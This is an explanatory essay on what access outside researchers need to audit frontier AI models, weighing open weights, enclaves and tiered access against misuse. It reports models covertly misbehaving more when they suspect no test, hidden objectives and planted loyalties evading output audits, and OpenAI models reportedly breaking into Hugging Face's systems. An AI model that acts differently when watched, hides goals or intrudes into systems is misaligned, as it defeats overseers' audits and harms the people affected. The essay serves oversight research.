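Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, analysed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The access researchers needed varied a lot by field. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety, five relied entirely on an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) or the 19 on alignment did. About three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

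Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that their access to models had determined which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of words that a user has renamed x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but outsiders could not look inside it, and the open models they could examine did it so badly that there was little to explain. Lacking information about how a model was trained, one researcher published an explanation of its behaviour that assumed a particular kind of training, then learned that the model had never had it.

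Safety researchers are less held back by the weakness of open models now that the best ones are only months behind closed models. They still lack information, because most developers who publish weights don't release their training data.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explained why testing a model's answers has limits however many tests an auditor runs. Tests can show that a fault exists but cannot prove that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. An auditor might suspect, for example, that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With access only to outputs, she can ask many questions and find no difference. With access to the internals, she can also check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If she finds no trace of it, she has a much better reason to rule out this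 kind of flattery.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reasonably recommends output testing as the minimum for an audit because it is the least intrusive method, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage has weakened since 2024 because models now often recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 where it guessed that it was in a test. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it has recognised a test. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test without writing so 6.5% of the time, while it put that recognition into words 0.8% of the time.

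Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 result is still hard to dismiss, because an ordinary customer could not have run the experiment. The Mythos Preview result is weaker support for outside access, because Anthropic's own staff obtained it.

Different questions therefore need different access:

| What the researcher wants to establish | Access needed |
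|---|---|
| A model can do something dangerous | Outputs, ideally with safeguards off |
| Its answers are biased or false | Outputs |
| Safety training has hidden a dangerous ability without removing it | Fine-tuning |
| It behaves differently when it suspects a test | Editable reasoning or internals |
| It has no hidden objective | Internals and training data, and even these may not settle it |
| People are coming to harm through its use | Usage records |

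The row on hidden objectives is the hardest. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests of outputs largely missed a planted loyalty that inspecting the training data revealed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They also concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to tell the two apart. They cite detectors that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic trials while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, such a detector would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught.

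Even full access to a model does not show how people use it. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after researchers found that chatbots often got them wrong. Without usage data, outsiders could not tell whether the restriction protected voters from false information or deprived them of useful help.

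### What access adds for an attacker

If an attacker could do the same damage with a search engine or a model they already have, new access adds no harm. The relevant risk is therefore what access adds beyond those alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

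In biology, the answer depends on whether the test takes place at a computer or a laboratory bench. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices using models did better on computer-based tasks than novices who had only the internet, and better than experts.

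In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models with the safety classifiers off. Four people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five without. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and pooling the results suggested that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may not have helped.

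This is the best available evidence on what novices gain, and it is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It provides little information about trained biologists, who are better at noticing when a model is wrong, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Open-weight alternatives to closed models are improving fast at hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. At the time, access to a leading closed model would have helped someone a lot against hard targets and less against easy ones. But that advantage doesn't last. According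 to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of long simulated attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

A developer can estimate the added risk before releasing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment has to consider malicious fine-tuning, since anyone can retrain a published model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models, according to its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The retrained model was weaker than the closed model o3, and added at most a little to the biological abilities of existing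 open models.

This comparison is sensible for one release but can mislead over a series. If each new model adds only 5% to the danger of the one before, each increase looks small, but the danger doubles after 15 releases. A developer should also compare its model with a fixed starting point.

Severity matters as much as likelihood. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI as a credible concern. It also matters whether a developer can withdraw access, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights. Governments can do little more, since export controls work only at certain chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

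### Open weights, broad access or a short list

Publishing the weights lets researchers work without permission. The company then cannot refuse a critic, change the model halfway through a study or read the results before publication. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 10 of the 18 academic papers used open models, and only five relied on an API. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models help people whom the large developers neglect, such as speakers of less common languages, and spread influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems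 in July.

The obvious objection to open-sourcing a model is that attackers get it too, can remove its safeguards, and can keep it permanently. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Supporters have two good replies. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so only well-resourced attackers can misuse them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that this prevents misuse more robustly than safeguards added later, though it calls such methods immature overall.

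The point about computing power is weaker than it looks, because attackers can rent it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Filtering is more promising, at least for biology, because a researcher who studies deception doesn't need a model that knows virology. Hacking would be much harder to filter out because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

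In their framework, Tse and colleagues call for stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add protections to an open model after releasing it. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework. Its acceptance of this principle is somewhat persuasive because the company has a commercial interest in releasing model weights.

Broad controlled access would give many researchers more than the public gets while the model stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane suggested giving researchers special logins and having a neutral third party decide who may do what. Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API that would offer fine-tuning, stable versions and information about training, with the most sensitive features reserved for people who had earned more trust. Casper and colleagues described a version in which auditors develop their tests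 on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such access would suit many academics, who could study a leading model without the cost of hosting it.

As more people get research access, more of them will lie about their purpose or lose their access keys. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a model without refusals. An interface that returns too much internal detail may also let a user work out the model's design or reconstruct its weights. Developers can reduce these risks by restricting what each project gets, since few projects need every kind of access at once. Someone studying a model's internals can usually leave its safeguards on, and someone testing its hacking ability can often do without the internals. The developer can also limit how much anyone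 extracts and close the accounts of users who misbehave. These measures work well against most of the risk, but they fail against a user who needs only one dangerous reply.

A short approved list is easiest to justify when a single bad recipient could do enormous damage. The holder can vet ten people far more thoroughly than a thousand, and can show them much more. Casper and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work under such arrangements. They add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies constantly hire from each other.

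Ten assessors with deep access may miss faults that a much larger group of outsiders would find. Suppose each assessor has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault, and each of a thousand outsiders has a 0.1% chance. If everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person finds the fault is about 40% for the assessors and 63% for the outsiders. The developer also picks the ten assessors, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion.

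Defenders of a short list can reply that even a thousand outsiders could not find some faults, such as those that appear only in the training records. The list is therefore a good way to study a company's most dangerous models and its internal procedures, but a poor substitute for wider access to everything else.

### Researchers without credentials

Only one of the 66 papers that Bucknall and Trager studied came from independent researchers. That figure exaggerates their disadvantage, because the sample consists of papers by five AI organisations and later work that cited those papers. Still, people without an employer are at a real disadvantage, as the higher tiers of the cyber programmes show.

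Early-career researchers need a record of good work to get access, but they need access to produce that work. Money is also a barrier, even to basic testing. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant, unless OpenAI provides credits.

Foreign researchers may have excellent credentials that a company cannot verify or a government will not accept. Open-weight models are the only ones many of them can study closely. Excluding these researchers also hurts everyone else, because they are more likely to notice when a model's safeguards fail in their language.

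Bucknall and Trager admit that tiers of access raise awkward questions about who belongs in each and what counts as research. Participants at a May 2026 meeting hosted by RUSI, a British defence think tank, had not settled these questions either. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there is still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. A developer could make tiered access fairer by judging the project before the person. For example, it could let anyone write tests against a mock model, then run the promising ones on the real model for them. A newcomer with a good idea could then contribute without a famous supervisor and without ever having access to anything dangerous.

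### A worked comparison

A simple formula puts the two sides together. Let b be the chance that access leads to a useful safety finding and V the value of that finding. Let m be the chance of misuse, D the damage it would add to what attackers could do anyway, and r the share of that damage that detection and withdrawal prevent. Then:

Net value = b × V − m × D × (1 − r)

All the numbers below are illustrative. V is 100, and the three options are output-only access for a large group of verified researchers, an enclave where a few dozen people study the model's internals, and published weights.

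| | Output-only | Enclave | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a useful finding | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Expected benefit | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Chance of misuse | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Damage prevented | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Expected harm if D is 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| **Net value if D is 50** | **9** | **29.95** | **50** |
| Expected harm if D is 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 200 |
| **Net value if D is 1,000** | **−10** | **29** | **−140** |

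Publishing the weights is the best option when the added damage is low, because many more people can do research, but it is by far the worst when the added damage is high. The ranking changes when the added damage, D, is about 151, or one and a half times the value of a useful finding.

Other assumptions matter less. When D is 1,000, the enclave would rank first even if its monitoring prevented no damage. Published weights could rank above it only if their chance of misuse fell from 20% to about 3%. When D is 50, the benefits matter more, and the enclave would rank first if publication gave a 35% chance of a useful finding instead of 60%. Someone who wants to publish a fairly harmless model therefore has to show that outsiders will learn things from it that they could not learn in an enclave.

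The added damage also depends on how soon attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere. Suppose publishing a leading closed model would add 25 units of damage for each month until an equivalent open model appeared. UK AISI measured a gap between closed and open models of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At four months the added damage would be 100 units, which favours publication, and at seven months it would be 175, which favours the enclave.

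### Why the answer depends on the capability

The case for open weights is good for an ability such as summarising documents, where the added damage is small. The case is harder to judge for hacking. Publication should do less damage if defenders have had time to fix vulnerabilities first, which favours starting with restricted access and widening it later.

Defenders have fewer options against biological threats than against software attacks. They cannot repair human bodies as they repair software, and a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than an update takes to reach a browser. The worst possible harm is also much greater. It makes sense to withhold a model that could substantially help someone cause an epidemic, even when the chance of misuse seems tiny, and to give safety researchers a version without that knowledge.

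The averages in the table become unreliable when harms like these are possible. Suppose that publishing weights also carries a small chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds 10 to the expected harm, and publication remains the best option for the less dangerous model. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds 1,000 and outweighs everything else in the table.

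A record of past releases would barely help distinguish these two rates. The chance of 100 releases without a catastrophe is 90% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one. Experiments have a similar problem when successes are rare. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine people completed the core sequence, so the direct comparison between the groups was compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times.

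A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can often gain by waiting, because publication cannot be undone. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that D is 50 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. On the table's figures, publishing now is slightly better than keeping the model in an enclave, with an average net value of 31 compared with 29.9. But if six months of tests in the enclave would reveal the true value of D, and benefits and harms build up evenly over a year, waiting for the results before choosing is worth about 38.9. That advantage disappears if nobody runs the tests or if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.
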